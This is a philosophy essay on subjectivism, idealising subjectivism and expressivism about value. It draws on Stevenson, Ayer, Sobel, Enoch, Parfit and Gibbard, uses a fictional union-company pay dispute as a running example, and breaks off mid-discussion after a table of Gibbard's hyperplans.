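# Subjectivism about value, conflicting approvals and the need for a common standard

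## What it means for approval to settle a question of value

Subjectivism about value is the view that whether something is good or bad, right or wrong, depends on what somebody approves of. Expressivism, a related view, holds that a person who calls something good is expressing a favourable attitude to it, not reporting that attitude or any other fact. Realists think that at least some questions about value have answers that do not depend on anyone's attitudes. Much of the argument between these camps concerns the meaning of words and the nature of moral facts, but it also matters in practice, because people who approve of different things sometimes have to share one decision, rule or document. If approval settles what is good, it is not obvious what settles the question when people's approvals conflict.

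### Approval and evaluative questions

A question is evaluative if it asks what is good, bad, right, wrong or better, as opposed to what is the case. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson, in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), gave the plainest forms, which ask whether so-and-so is good and whether one alternative is better than another. "Does a machinist at this plant earn enough?" is an evaluative question, while "What does she earn?" is a factual one. Questions about what people value are also factual. In one of the essays collected as *Facts and Values* (1963), Stevenson imagined two men who differ over whether most voters will favour a proposed tax. The two might like the tax equally well, but they have an ordinary difference of belief about other people's attitudes, which a count of the votes would resolve.

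Approval is a favourable attitude that disposes a person to choose, support or praise something. Beliefs influence approval, but it is not itself a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* includes Stevenson's example of a chess expert who opens weakly against a novice. The expert may mistakenly think the move is strong, or may know it is weak and want to be kind, so an onlooker could explain the same move by a belief or by a wish.

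Approval also varies in strength. Stevenson thought that someone who merely likes a thing is pleased by its success and disappointed by its failure, whereas someone who morally approves of it feels secure when it succeeds and indignant when it fails. These examples are rough and inaccurate, as he acknowledged, but they show the range of attitudes the word covers. Approval can be as mild as a taste for one restaurant over another or as strong as a conviction that workers deserve more pay.

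### Reporting, expressing and making true

The slogan that approval settles questions of value conflates three claims: that a value judgement reports approval, that it expresses approval, and that approval makes it true.

Suppose that a person who says "this is good" is reporting that she approves of it. Stevenson attributed a definition of this kind to Hobbes, that "good" means what the speaker desires, and a related one to Hume, that it means what most people approve of. (He later admitted that he had oversimplified Hume and perhaps Hobbes too.) Each definition implies a way to prove a value judgement. Under the first, a person does so by making sure that she has not misread her own desires, and under the second, roughly, by taking a vote. Stevenson found both procedures far from anything that people usually accept as proof.

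Expressing an attitude differs from reporting it. The English philosopher A. J. Ayer, in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), explained the difference with boredom. A man can say that he is bored, or he can express his boredom through tone and gestures while talking about something else, without asserting that he is bored. Ayer thought that moral talk expresses feeling in this second way. For him, telling someone "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" amounts to saying "You stole that money" in a peculiar tone of horror.

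He also gave a test for telling the two views apart. Somebody says that tolerance is a virtue, and a listener replies, "You don't approve of it." The listener has contradicted the speaker if she was reporting her approval, but not if she was only expressing it, because then she made no statement about her feelings for him to deny. He may still have accused her of insincerity.

The claim about truth is also separate. A banknote is money because people accept it in payment, yet a child who points at one and says "that's money" is not reporting on anyone's habits. Similarly, someone could hold that approval makes things good while granting that people who call things good seldom have approval in mind. *Simple Ethical Subjectivism*, a teaching page from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, says that an action is right if and only if the speaker approves of it. This formula is not quite enough,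 because a perfect judge of independent moral facts would also approve of all and only the right actions. The subjectivist has to add that the action is right because the speaker approves of it, and not the other way round.

A subjectivist also has to decide whose approval counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* gives several candidates, including the speaker, the speaker and her friends, the members of her society, and everybody. In simple subjectivism, only the speaker's approval counts, so "X is good" either means that the speaker approves of X or is true because she does.

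An argument against one of these claims may not defeat another. Ayer rejected the reporting view, arguing that a man who confesses that he sometimes approves of what is bad does not contradict himself. This is a good argument about meaning, but it is weaker against someone who says only that approval makes things good, since people can be wrong about what makes a thing what it is without contradicting themselves. For example, someone who thinks that a banknote would still be money if nobody had ever accepted it is wrong about money but can still understand the word "money". A subjectivist of this kind must still explain the man's confession. One way is to adopt idealising subjectivism, on which value depends on what a person would approve of if better informed or more reflective. The man's present approval can then be a mistake by the standard of his own better-informed approval.

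Approval settles a question of value in different senses for simple subjectivists and expressivists. For a simple subjectivist, the speaker's approval determines the correct answer, much as the money in a till determines the correct answer to how much it holds. For an expressivist like Ayer, the question has no correct answer of that kind, and approval settles it only in the sense that the person has made up her mind, as she does when she makes a decision.

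### Closing a question and closing a quarrel

A question of value can be settled for one person, who stops wondering what to think, or between several people, who stop arguing with one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stevenson drew a similar distinction between personal and interpersonal problems. Someone with a personal problem may have mixed feelings about a piece of legislation, or may have no feelings about it yet but need to vote on it. Her question is settled once she is firmly for or against the legislation, whatever her neighbours think.

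If simple subjectivism is true, a person's approval can settle a question of value for him without settling what he and others should do together. Suppose two friends plan to eat together, but one wants a restaurant with music and the other wants a quiet one. On this view, neither has anything further to find out about which place would be better, except perhaps whether he has misjudged his own feelings. Yet they still haven't agreed on where to eat. Forming these preferences may even have caused the disagreement, since an hour earlier, when neither had a view, they would have gone into the first restaurant they came to.

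Ending a quarrel does not settle the question of value either. The friends can toss a coin and go to the quiet restaurant, but the one who wanted music will still think they chose badly.

Each friend probably approves of eating together more than he approves of either restaurant, as a subjectivist might point out, and this gives both of them a reason to be flexible. But because they have the same reason, it doesn't tell them which one should give way. So even if approval settles the question for each friend individually, it may not yet settle what the two should do together.

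### Differing, disagreeing and clashing

Many differences do not need to be resolved. One neighbour fills his garden with roses and the next fills hers with vegetables. Each thinks their own garden is the better use of the ground, but neither minds what the other does. Stevenson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that people may leave a difference alone because, among other reasons, they foresee no clash, are too timid or aloof to make an issue of it, or think others capable of leading their own lives.

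When two friends argue about whether a film they have just seen was any good, they disagree, because each thinks the other is wrong about the film. Their disagreement has little practical effect, since each can get on with the evening whatever the other thinks.

Suppose that two families want to rent the same flat because they agree that it is the best in the street and worth the money. Their agreement leads to a practical clash, a situation in which two parties cannot both carry out their aims, whether or not their judgements differ. The diners have both a practical clash and a difference of judgement, which is one reason the two are easy to confuse.

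It is harder to say what the disagreement over the film consists in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* contains two accounts of disagreement. On the first, people disagree when they hold inconsistent views about a single claim, as when one believes and the other denies that the Earth is more than four thousand years old. Stevenson called this disagreement in belief, in which the beliefs cannot both be true. On the second, which suits philosophers who do not think that moral convictions are beliefs, people disagree when their attitudes clash. Stevenson called this disagreement in attitude, in which the attitudes cannot both be satisfied.

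He added the condition that neither party is content to leave the other's belief or attitude alone. Later philosophers have mostly dropped this condition, because two people who have never heard of each other seem able to disagree. Without it, however, many more people count as disagreeing in attitude. The families who want the flat do, because each favours an outcome in which the others don't get it, even though they would not think they disagree about anything. Some philosophers, following G. E. Moore, doubt that a simple subjectivist can find any disagreement between people who approve of opposite things. For now it is enough that merely differing, disagreeing and clashing do not always occur together in ordinary life, whichever theory of disagreement is right.

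### The union, the company and the report

A pay dispute adapted from Stevenson illustrates these distinctions together. In his original version, a union representative argues that wages at a company ought to be higher, and the company's representative replies that they ought not to be. The two may also disagree about the facts, such as how much the cost of living has risen or what the company earns. The version below removes the factual disagreement and adds a document.

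Suppose that the union has asked for a rise of 6 per cent. Both sides accept the same (fictional) figures:

- Prices have gone up by 6 per cent since the last settlement, and wages have not moved.
- The company could pay the rise and still make a profit, though a smaller one than last year's.
- Other firms in the area pay for the same work what this company pays now.

The union's members approve of pay that keeps its buying power, and they think a profitable employer has no excuse for letting that buying power fall. The company's managers approve of paying the going rate and investing the profit in new machinery.

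Under an existing agreement, the union and the company must negotiate from a single report on the proposed wage rise, and its author has to say whether the rise is fair. The report does not bind anyone to a wage. It is an output, meaning a single product that several parties receive or must rely on, so the author cannot write one verdict for the union and another for the company. The union's members and the managers have each made up their minds about fairness. The author can record both opinions accurately and still not know whether to call the rise fair. She lacks a common standard, which is a rule or point of view by which both parties judge the same matter and to which each can hold the other.

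Stevenson held that two people could share all their beliefs, make no error and leave out no evidence, yet still have opposed attitudes because of temperament, early training or social status. He claimed only that this is logically possible and declined to say how likely it is, so one may doubt that it ever happens in real disputes. Real wage disputes are no doubt full of factual mistakes, and correcting them may bring the sides closer together. The example assumes that these mistakes have been corrected and concerns whatever conflict remains.

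Philosophers have proposed at least five things that could end the dispute over whether the rise is fair, and they mean different things by ending it. A simple subjectivist can say that each party's own approval settles the question for that party, and that no further question about fairness remains. For Stevenson, the dispute ends when the parties agree in attitude, which here means that both come to favour the same wage. Others would have the union and the company correct their approvals from a common point of view that does not depend on which side receives the money and which pays it. An agreed judge or a bargain can stop the quarrel without changing anyone's opinion about fairness. Realists appeal to a fact about fairness that is independent of attitudes. This fact would make the report's verdict true or false even if both sides rejected the report, though they could still disagree about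 what the fact is.

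## One person's approval as the last word

The pay dispute is hard partly because what each side gets affects the other. Subjectivism is easier to assess when a choice affects only one person, because nobody else's approval can then conflict with hers. If her approval cannot settle what is good even for her, it is unlikely to settle a dispute with her employer.

### The case for subjectivism

Someone who likes chocolate ice cream more than vanilla, and knows how both taste, has a reason to order chocolate. It would be odd to look for some further fact about chocolate that makes her preference correct. In *How to be a Subjectivist* (2017), the philosopher David Sobel calls matters of taste subjectivism's home turf. He argues that when people choose food, clothes or music to please themselves, an option benefits them only if they like or favour it in some way, at least when they are rational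 and aware of what it is like. He calls this the Minimal Resonance Constraint. He thinks philosophers who reject it mostly rely on cases unrelated to taste, which cannot show that a person's likings lack authority over her choice of ice cream.

A similar thought applies to a person's good more generally. If a man's doctor, parents and priest all agree that his life is going very well, but nothing in it appeals to him even when he sees it clearly, it is hard to believe them. Sobel quotes the philosopher Peter Railton, who thought that a conception of someone's good would be "intolerably alienated" if that good might fail to engage that person in any way. Sobel agrees but admits that many reasonable views deny this, so a subjectivist who assumes it is begging the question.

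Subjectivists also offer two more general arguments. The first is about motivation. Bernard Williams held that a person's reasons must be able to move her to act, at least after sound deliberation. If only desires can move people, her reasons must depend on what she desires, or would desire after deliberating. A realist, however, has to explain why someone who learns an independent fact about value should care about it. The second argument is that subjectivism needs no facts beyond psychology, so subjectivists don't have to explain what an independent fact about value would be or how anyone could know it.

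Sobel defends subjectivism but is wary of both arguments. He thinks some reasons need not be able to motivate anyone in the way Williams describes, and he points out that some rival views also rely only on natural facts. Most of the support for subjectivism therefore has to come from taste and from a person's own good. Sobel doesn't extend the view to what is morally right, where he thinks it looks misguided.

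### When approval seems mistaken

According to simple subjectivism, a person who knows what she approves of cannot be mistaken about what is good for her. Critics object that people often make such mistakes and later admit them. Some of these mistakes are much harder for the subjectivist to explain than others.

A false belief need not cause much trouble for a simple subjectivist. Sobel borrows from Williams the case of a person who wants the drink in front of her because she thinks it is gin and tonic, when it is really petrol and tonic. The subjectivist can say that she approves of drinking gin and is wrong only about whether this glass contains it. Her mistake is about the means to something she wants, so her approval of gin can stand.

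Regret is a harder case. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), Sobel describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. She may want the marriage for its own sake, not as a means to happiness. A simple subjectivist could say that the marriage is good for her while she approves of it and bad for her once she stops. This is consistent, but it doesn't help her decide whether to marry him, because she wants to know which attitude to go by. She can't always go by the later one, because regret can pass, as when a man regrets retiring one day and is glad of it again the next.

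Other approvals look suspect because of where they came from. Suppose a machinist has missed promotion so often that she has stopped wanting to be a supervisor, and now sincerely says she prefers her machine. Or a student's parents have pressed him towards law for so long that he has come to share their enthusiasm. Philosophers call preferences like the machinist's, which adjust to what a person thinks she can get, adaptive preferences. Neither she nor the student need believe anything false about the jobs. Dismissing their approvals because of their causes would also count against people's love for the town they grew up in, since most would have loved a different town if they had grown up there. The subjectivist needs to explain what is wrong with the machinist's contentment without assuming that the supervisor's job is really better.

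A person's approvals can also conflict. A smoker wants a cigarette and wishes he didn't. Simple subjectivism seems to imply that smoking is both good and bad for him, unless one of these attitudes counts for more. Many people would side with his wish to be free of the craving, but that wish is another of his attitudes, and at the moment it may be the weaker one. As Sobel notes, Michael Smith has argued that desire-based theories of reasons have no rationale for favouring a person's desires about her desires over whichever desire is strongest.

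### From actual to idealised approval

Idealising subjectivists respond by asking what a person would approve of under better conditions. They usually improve these conditions in several steps, each meant to remove a kind of mistake.

The first step is to give her full information. The woman with the glass would put it down if she knew what was in it. But information alone may not change the bride's mind. She could read an accurate account of how the marriage would go, believe it, and still want to marry because she can't imagine being bored by this man at forty.

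So the second step adds vivid imagination. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote of what a person would desire if she had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of getting it. With such a forecast, the bride would know that there would be many silent evenings and what they would feel like. This step also covers goods that a person doesn't yet want. Sobel imagines that he doesn't want pineapple but would love it if he tried it, in which case eating some would benefit him.

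The smoker may still be torn after both steps, because he can picture the cigarette and the cough equally well. The third step therefore requires his approvals to be coherent, so that he is not both for and against smoking once he has taken everything into account. Coherence doesn't determine which attitude he should give up, since he could achieve it by losing his desire to smoke or by ceasing to mind that he has it.

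Many subjectivists also hold that a person's reasons depend on what a fully informed version of her would want for her as she is now, an adjustment that Sobel, in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism* (2011), traces to Railton. A fully informed bride would have no desire to find out more about her fiancé because she would already know everything, yet the actual bride has good reason to find out more. The example also shows why Sobel rejects Williams's requirement. The actual bride may not care to find out more and the informed one has no need to, so the reason can exist without moving either of them.

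Subjectivists can't include "caring about the right things" among the improvements, because this would presuppose a standard independent of the person's attitudes. Sobel says that the procedure must not rule out any particular object of approval in advance. But this condition is too easy to meet, since a theory that counted only what a person desires on Tuesdays would meet it. Subjectivists still have to explain why information and imagination count as improvements when arbitrary conditions like the day of the week do not.

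### Enoch's challenge and Sobel's reply

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch argued that subjectivists cannot justify idealising. Sobel presents the argument as a dilemma. Subjectivists have a natural reason to give authority to a person's actual desires, but those desires are often a poor guide to what is good for her. Idealised desires are a better guide, but the only good reasons for preferring them require giving up subjectivism.

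Enoch compares idealising a person with repairing a watch. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to change the watch's battery, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, changing the battery couldn't make the watch more accurate. Likewise, if approval makes things good, it seems that better information couldn't make approval more accurate.

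Enoch also considers the defence that idealised approval simply fits our judgements better. He thinks that philosophers could construct many theories to fit those judgements, and that a theory needs something else in its favour. Another defence is that people who are unsure what would be good for them do try to imagine their options fully. Enoch replies that they do this because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that it helps them discover independent facts about value. He allows one exception, for subjectivists who openly propose to revise our ordinary thinking about value by keeping the habit of getting informed and dropping the belief in independent facts. Sobel says that many prominent subjectivists have offered their theories in this spirit, which makes the exception a large one.

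Sobel's main reply is that idealised approval can be accurate about what the options would be like, and that these are ordinary facts, not facts about value. He describes a careful test of which ice cream somebody likes best. The testers might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order. They can have good reasons for this without knowing which flavour she will prefer or thinking she ought to prefer one. Similarly, the bride's desire is in a sense for the marriage she falsely imagines. If she wanted the marriage after an accurate forecast, her desire would be for the marriage as it really is.

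Enoch could say that idealising gives up what made subjectivism attractive, the close connection between a person's good and the person as she actually is. Sobel thinks the connection survives. For example, visitors to a town who ask local people which restaurants are good don't find the desires they would form after hearing the answer threatening or alien. Dale Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, agrees that subjectivism itself calls for idealised attitudes, though he thinks most subjectivists are wrong about how it does.

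I think Sobel's reply works for information and imagination, but much less well for coherence. The smoker already has an accurate view of cigarettes, so making his attitudes consistent wouldn't make it more accurate. The reply also doesn't help with the machinist if she knows what a supervisor's day is like. Sobel himself says that an idealisation loses this rationale to the extent that it can't be relied on to give an accurate forecast.

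The ice cream example is also open to an objection. The taster may have wanted enjoyment all along, and she may be using the test only to find out which flavour will provide it. In that case she is like the woman with the petrol, and a simple subjectivist can deal with both of them. Sobel answers that Enoch can't make this objection, since Enoch demands a special justification even from subjectivists who count only what people want for its own sake. That is a fair answer to Enoch, but others could still object. The harder cases are those in which a forecast would change what a person wants for its own sake, and the ice cream test may not be one of them.

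### A cellist with two informed selves

Even people drawn to idealising subjectivism worry that idealised approval may be a poor standard. It may give no single answer (indeterminacy), the choice of which idealisation counts may itself depend on idealised approval (circularity), and a person may end up waiting for a verdict that only she can give (passivity).

Suppose a cellist is offered a seat in a touring orchestra and a job teaching children in her home town, and nobody else minds which she takes. To find out which would be better for her, we imagine a version of her who has spent ten years in each job and remembers both accurately.

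- In one version she tours first. By the time she reaches the classroom she is used to playing with excellent musicians, and scales with nine-year-olds bore her. She prefers the orchestra.
- In the other version she teaches first. She grows fond of her pupils and of sleeping in her own bed, so the tour seems lonely when it comes. She prefers the school.

Both versions of the person know the same facts about the two jobs, have vividly experienced both, and have coherent attitudes. The procedure seems reasonable in both cases, but it leads to opposite verdicts.

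An ice cream taster can rinse her mouth between flavours. To do the same, the cellist would have to forget the first job before starting the second, but then no version of her could compare the two. Sobel raised a similar difficulty about first kisses. A person who has had many kisses can't learn from having another what a kiss would be like for someone who has never kissed anyone.

We could ask the cellist which order of experience she trusts more, but she may have no opinion, or one as poorly informed as her opinion about the jobs. If we ask an idealised version of her instead, we have to choose which version. The one who prefers touring may say that teaching first made the other timid, and the one who prefers teaching may say that touring first spoiled the other. Each approves of the process that produced her, so neither can show that her own process was better.

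Now suppose that the order makes no difference and every informed version of the cellist prefers the orchestra. She can still ask whether to go along with them. If she treats them as experts reporting a fact about her good, she departs from subjectivism, which holds that their approval is what makes the orchestra good for her. If an informed version wonders what to choose, telling her to choose whatever she would choose if she were informed doesn't help, because she already is. At some point she has to make up her mind without consulting another version of herself. A subjectivist can soften this worry by relying on likings, which people have without deciding to. But the cellist likes things about both jobs, and she still has to decide how much each of them matters.

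I think the best response is to accept that idealised approval may settle only some choices. Every informed version of the cellist might turn down a third offer, a job selling insurance that she is considering only to impress her brother. Taking that job would then be a mistake by her own standards, even if there is no single answer about whether she should choose the orchestra or the school.

### Parfit's Agony Argument

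Derek Parfit thought that a person's informed approval could go much more badly wrong than this. Sobel discusses his Agony Argument as it stood in a 2009 draft of Parfit's *On What Matters*. It is about reasons for action, but a subjectivist about a person's good faces much the same problem. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Everyone has a reason now to want to avoid their own future agony, and to try to avoid it if they can.
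2. According to subjective theories, a person's reasons all depend on what would fulfil her present desires or aims, or those she would now have after ideal deliberation.
3. Somebody could know that she will be in agony later and, even after ideal deliberation, have no desire now that avoiding it would serve.
4. So subjective theories imply that this person has no reason now to avoid the agony.
5. This contradicts the first premise, so subjective theories are false.

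The argument works only if the agony is in the future. Parfit accepts that a sensation counts as agony only if the person having it intensely dislikes it, and he does not dispute that she will then want it to stop. So a subjectivist can explain why she has a reason to stop agony she is already in. But Parfit thinks that people can dislike only sensations they are having now, and a person who will hate the pain tomorrow may not care about it today.

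One could deny the third premise by claiming that anybody who vividly imagined the agony would want to avoid it. Sobel expects this to be true in most actual cases but grants that there may be exceptions, and a single possible exception is enough for Parfit's argument.

Sobel therefore challenges the third premise in another way. He accepts the restriction to present desires for the sake of argument, but he thinks ideal deliberation requires more than information and imagination. It must also follow what he calls the Reasons Transfer Principle: if a person will later have a reason to get something, she has a reason now to help make that happen. She will have a reason to escape the agony when it comes, because she will hate it, so she has a reason now to prevent it. If she still has no desire to prevent it, she has not deliberated ideally. Parfit thought that subjectivists couldn't say this,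 since they allow that a fully rational person might care about anything at all. Sobel replies that the principle doesn't require anyone to care about any particular thing. It applies only to what she will care about, and requires her to take that into account in advance. He thinks this is much like requiring people to take the means to their ends, which subjectivists have always been able to do.

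One objection to this principle comes from Thomas Nagel, who suggested that whatever justifies giving weight to a person's future concerns may also justify giving weight to other people's. Sobel answers that a person's future concerns are her own in a way that her neighbour's are not, because she will be the same person tomorrow. Another objection is that past desires would have to count too. A child may want to drive a fire engine when he is fifty, but if he has lost interest by then, his old wish seems to give him no reason to do it. Sobel replies that perhaps only a desire to have something now gives an ultimate reason to get it. The man of fifty has no such desire to drive the fire engine, while the person in agony will certainly want it to stop.

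A harder case is someone who knows that she will become cruel and want to torture people. Her future desires don't seem to give her any reason to help satisfy them. Sobel sets cases like this aside and admits that they need more discussion. He also says he has done little to show that the principle is true, beyond pointing out how intuitive it is.

Parfit would presumably say that a theory containing this principle isn't subjectivist. Sobel disagrees, but he wouldn't much mind losing the label. On his theory, all of a person's reasons would still ultimately come from attitudes she has no reason to have. I think he is right that the Agony Argument doesn't show that agony would be bad for someone who never minded it. But the argument does seem to defeat any theory on which only a person's present approval counts, however well informed it is. If she is indifferent to tomorrow's agony, she is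 wrong about what she has reason to do, because she will mind it tomorrow.

### How far approval is final

Parfit's case leaves open whether a person can be wrong about her own good when her present, informed and future attitudes all agree. John Rawls imagined a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. Most people think this would be a waste of time. Sobel points out that the case troubles a subjectivist only if the man understands exactly what a life of friendship and more meaningful activity would be like, still prefers the grass, and never regrets it. Sobel finds it less clear that such a man would be better off at a cocktail party. I am also unsure. A realist can insist that the man's life is going badly, but it is hard to say what he is missing that would be any good to him.

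If this is right, approval comes closest to being final when a person knows what her options are like and won't mind her choice later. Many small choices about food and clothes meet this condition, but few choices of a career or a husband do. In these larger choices, her present approval can be mistaken, judged by what she would approve of if she knew more or by what she will mind later. If her informed approvals conflict, as the cellist's do, a subjectivist has no further standard to apply, and the person simply has to choose. The machinist is still a problem, because her preference might change with experience. If she would still prefer her machine after ten good years as a supervisor, a subjectivist should probably accept that the machine is better for her. But if those years changed what she wants, it is unclear whether they would have corrected her preference or replaced it.

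The bride's friends may know better than she does how the marriage would turn out, and they may be right that it would be bad for her. On a subjectivist view, though, they are right only because of how she herself would feel about it. Being right does not by itself entitle them to decide for her or stop the wedding.

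## Ending a dispute by bringing attitudes into agreement

Someone choosing only for herself can stop deliberating once she has made up her mind, but the union and the company have both made up their minds and still disagree. Expressivists have had to think hard about how such an argument can continue and what would end it, because on their view neither side is reporting a fact about fairness that the other has missed.

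### Ayer on arguing about value

G. E. Moore argued that simple subjectivism leaves no room for disputes about value. If a man who calls thrift a virtue is only reporting his approval, and another who calls it a vice is only reporting his disapproval, both may be telling the truth. Ayer saw that his own theory had much the same consequence, since two people who merely express opposite feelings don't contradict each other either. He accepted this and claimed that people never really dispute about questions of value.

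Ayer thought that people in a moral dispute are arguing about the facts. We tell an opponent that he has misread somebody's motive or overlooked the effects of an action, hoping that he will feel as we do once he has the facts right. This usually works, because he has had much the same moral education. If he still feels differently, we give up arguing and say that his moral sense is distorted, which for Ayer means only that the opponent's values differ from ours.

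People who share a principle can argue a little further. Suppose the union and the company both condemn breaking agreements, and the union finds a clause in the last settlement that ties pay to prices. The managers must then condemn their own position or be inconsistent. But whether the clause exists is a question of fact, and Ayer thought nobody could argue for the principle itself. In the actual pay dispute, there is no such clause and the two sides already accept the same figures. Ayer would say they have nothing left to argue about, though they can go on praising and condemning.

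Ayer noticed that moral words also stir up feeling and prompt action. "It is your duty to tell the truth" works partly as a command, while "it is good to tell the truth" is closer to a suggestion. Stevenson made this influence the centre of his theory.

### Judgements as influence

When you tell a man that he ought not to steal, you want him to disapprove of stealing as well as to know that other people do. Stevenson said his theory differed from earlier ones as irrigating a desert differs from describing it. He also imagined a munitions maker who declares that war is good. If the man meant only that he approved of war, people would believe him at once and he would not need to insist. If he found that few others approved, he might insist all the more.

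Stevenson explained this influence by what he called emotive meaning. A word has emotive meaning when the history of its use has given it a lasting tendency to produce feelings in people. "Old maid" and "elderly spinster" describe the same woman, but she will probably mind the first more. "Good" has a pleasing emotive meaning, so it is useful for encouraging people to favour things.

In *Ethics and Language* (1944), Stevenson used "I approve of this; do so as well" as a rough model of "this is good". The first half reports an attitude and the second half asks the hearer to share it. He knew the model was misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several of his complaints, including that an imperative is too blunt and makes the speaker seem interested only in converting people, when she may be willing to change her own mind. People also can't approve of something just because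 they have been told to.

Even so, the model suggests how there can be disputes about value, since two people can try to change each other's attitudes and can give reasons. In Stevenson's example of two friends choosing between the cinema and a concert, one mentions that a Garbo film is showing and the other that Toscanini is conducting. Like "we'll catch cold" said after "close the door", these facts make the hearer more inclined to do what the speaker wants, but they don't prove that either evening would be better.

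Many people will feel that this account leaves out what they wanted to know. When the woman writing the pay report asks herself whether the rise is fair, she doesn't seem to be asking somebody to sway her. Stevenson expected the objection that people want a truth about value, not influence, to guide their attitudes. He replied that he did not understand what this truth was supposed to be about. A realist will think he gave up too soon, but his account of how people argue could be largely right even if there is such a truth.

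### When the argument is over

According to Stevenson, an argument about value usually ends when the parties' attitudes agree, even if some of their beliefs still conflict. The argument continues if their beliefs agree but their attitudes don't.

To test the first half of this claim, suppose the union says that prices have risen by 6 per cent and the company says 4. Before they settle this, the managers accept the union's view that a profitable employer should be generous, and they favour the full pay rise whichever figure is right. The union will probably stop arguing about prices. Stevenson, whose own version of the dispute ends in a similar way, added that the union might raise the point again in a later dispute or in the newspapers.

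The original example illustrates the second half, since both sides accept every figure and neither thinks the matter is closed. They may look for further facts that could change somebody's mind, appeal to each other's emotions, agree to arbitration, or despair of a peaceful settlement. But if the managers point out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will call this irrelevant. On Stevenson's account, it is irrelevant because it is unlikely to change anyone's attitude to wages now.

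Realists can accept the second half too. They will say the argument continues because one side is still wrong about fairness, so the mere fact that it continues doesn't favour Stevenson's explanation.

The first half is more doubtful. Suppose the managers come to favour the rise only because their best machinists are leaving. They will pay it, and the argument over wages will end, but they may still think the union's demand was unfair. The author still won't know whether to call the rise fair. Stevenson could reply that wanting to pay is different from morally approving of paying, and that a dispute about fairness ends only when moral approval is shared. This reply seems right, but it means an expressivist has to say which attitude moral approval is.

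Merli (2008) argues in *Expressivism and the Limits of Moral Disagreement* that expressivists can't distinguish moral disagreements from other kinds unless they specify the attitude involved. But if they do specify it, some people who seem to be having a real moral dispute will lack that attitude. For example, if moral disapproval has to involve indignation, a negotiator who calls an offer unfair but is too tired to feel indignant may not count as morally disapproving. Stevenson can deal with this case, because he thought of attitudes as dispositions, and she may still be disposed to feel indignant. A harder case would be someone who has never been disposed to feel indignant about pay but argues about its fairness as seriously as anyone else.

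### Reasons, persuasion and manipulation

Stevenson distinguished rational from persuasive methods of changing attitudes by talking. A speaker uses a rational method when she offers a reason, which he defined as any statement about a matter of fact that a speaker considers likely to alter attitudes. The union might show that the managers' position is inconsistent, describe what a pay freeze would do to the machinists' families, or explain how the managers came to think of the going rate as fair. Oya (2019) points out in *Classical Emotivism* that such reasons can resolve a disagreement in attitude only where it rests on a disagreement in belief.

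When a disagreement in attitude doesn't rest on a disagreement in belief, Stevenson thought no rational method could settle it, but people could still use persuasion. He imagined a sympathetic man and a cold one who argue about public relief for the poor even though they agree about all its consequences. The sympathetic man may still describe the sufferings of the poor so movingly that the other comes to care about them. Stevenson did not look down on this kind of persuasion, because he thought people's characters grow through such contact with others.

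Persuasion can also work through definitions. In one of his examples, someone says that a friend lacks culture because he has had little schooling and makes grammatical mistakes. Another replies that culture "in the true and full sense" means imaginative sensitivity, which the friend has plenty of. The word "culture" still expresses praise under this definition, but for a different quality. The managers could do the same by saying that true fairness means paying the market rate.

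Stevenson's critics objected that his theory makes successful manipulation as good a way to end a dispute as good argument. According to the New World Encyclopedia, R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher who held a related view, developed his theory partly to defend rational moral argument against the "propaganda" he thought Stevenson encouraged. Richard Brandt, Stevenson's colleague, described a man who turns against socialised medicine because supporting it would get him thrown out of his favourite club. Stevenson's theory seemed to Brandt to count the thought of losing his membership as ethically relevant because it changed the man's attitude, though most people would say it has nothing to do with whether socialised medicine is good.

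Stevenson agreed with them about the club. But he thought that calling a reason irrelevant, in this sense, means saying that it ought not to influence the man, which is another value judgement. His theory describes how people change one another's attitudes, but doesn't cover which ways of doing so are acceptable. An expressivist can therefore condemn manipulation as strongly as anyone else, though her condemnation expresses an attitude towards it.

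This reply clears Stevenson of recommending manipulation, but it also means that his division between reason and persuasion can't be used to decide which endings to accept. Suppose that the managers falsely tell the union that the plant will close if wages go up, and the union's members come to oppose the rise. By Stevenson's definition the managers have used a rational method, since they made a factual claim that they expected to change attitudes. A machinist who moves the managers by describing her week, without telling them anything new, has used persuasion. Most people would think better of the machinist. The author may well agree, and may refuse to treat an agreement based on a lie as settling what is fair. But the parties' agreement in attitude gives her no reason to refuse. She has to rely on her own view of how people ought to reach agreement, which the union and the company may not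 share.

### Plans and the problem of embedding

Expressivists explain what a moral sentence means by the state of mind that people use it to express. This seems to work when a negotiator says, "The company ought to raise pay." It works less well when she says, "If the company ought to raise pay, it ought to do so before Christmas." The first part of this sentence uses the same words, but she doesn't express approval of a rise and may even oppose one. Yet the words must mean the same in both sentences for anyone to infer from the two that the company ought to raise pay before Christmas. Philosophers call this the embedding problem, or the Frege-Geach problem after Gottlob Frege and Peter Geach.

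Allan Gibbard offered a solution in *Thinking How to Live* (2003). *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement* (Dreier 2009) explains and criticises it. For Gibbard, someone who says what a person ought to do expresses a plan for what to do in that person's circumstances, which include everything relevant about the person, even her mood. So a union member who says that the company ought to raise pay is expressing a plan to raise it if she were in the managers' position, with their accounts and their worries. She need not expect to become a manager.

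Gibbard's sense of agreement helps to separate disagreements from practical clashes. Two families who want the same flat have opposed attitudes, but each family may also plan to try for the flat if they were in the other's position. They then have the same plans for both positions, so in Gibbard's sense they agree about what each ought to do, although only one family can have the flat.

Gibbard uses hyperplans to explain how such judgements fit into longer sentences. A hyperplan is a plan that settles what to do in every possible circumstance. Nobody has one, since people haven't decided what to do in most of the situations they could be in. But we can represent a person's state of mind by the set of all hyperplans that fit what she has decided so far. The set shrinks as she decides more.

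Suppose the only two possible circumstances are that prices have risen or that they have stayed flat, and the company can only raise pay or hold it. Then there are four hyperplans.

| Hyperplan | If prices have risen | If prices are flat |
|---|---|---|
| A | Raise | Raise |
| B | Raise | Hold |
| C | Hold | Raise |
| D | Hold | Hold |

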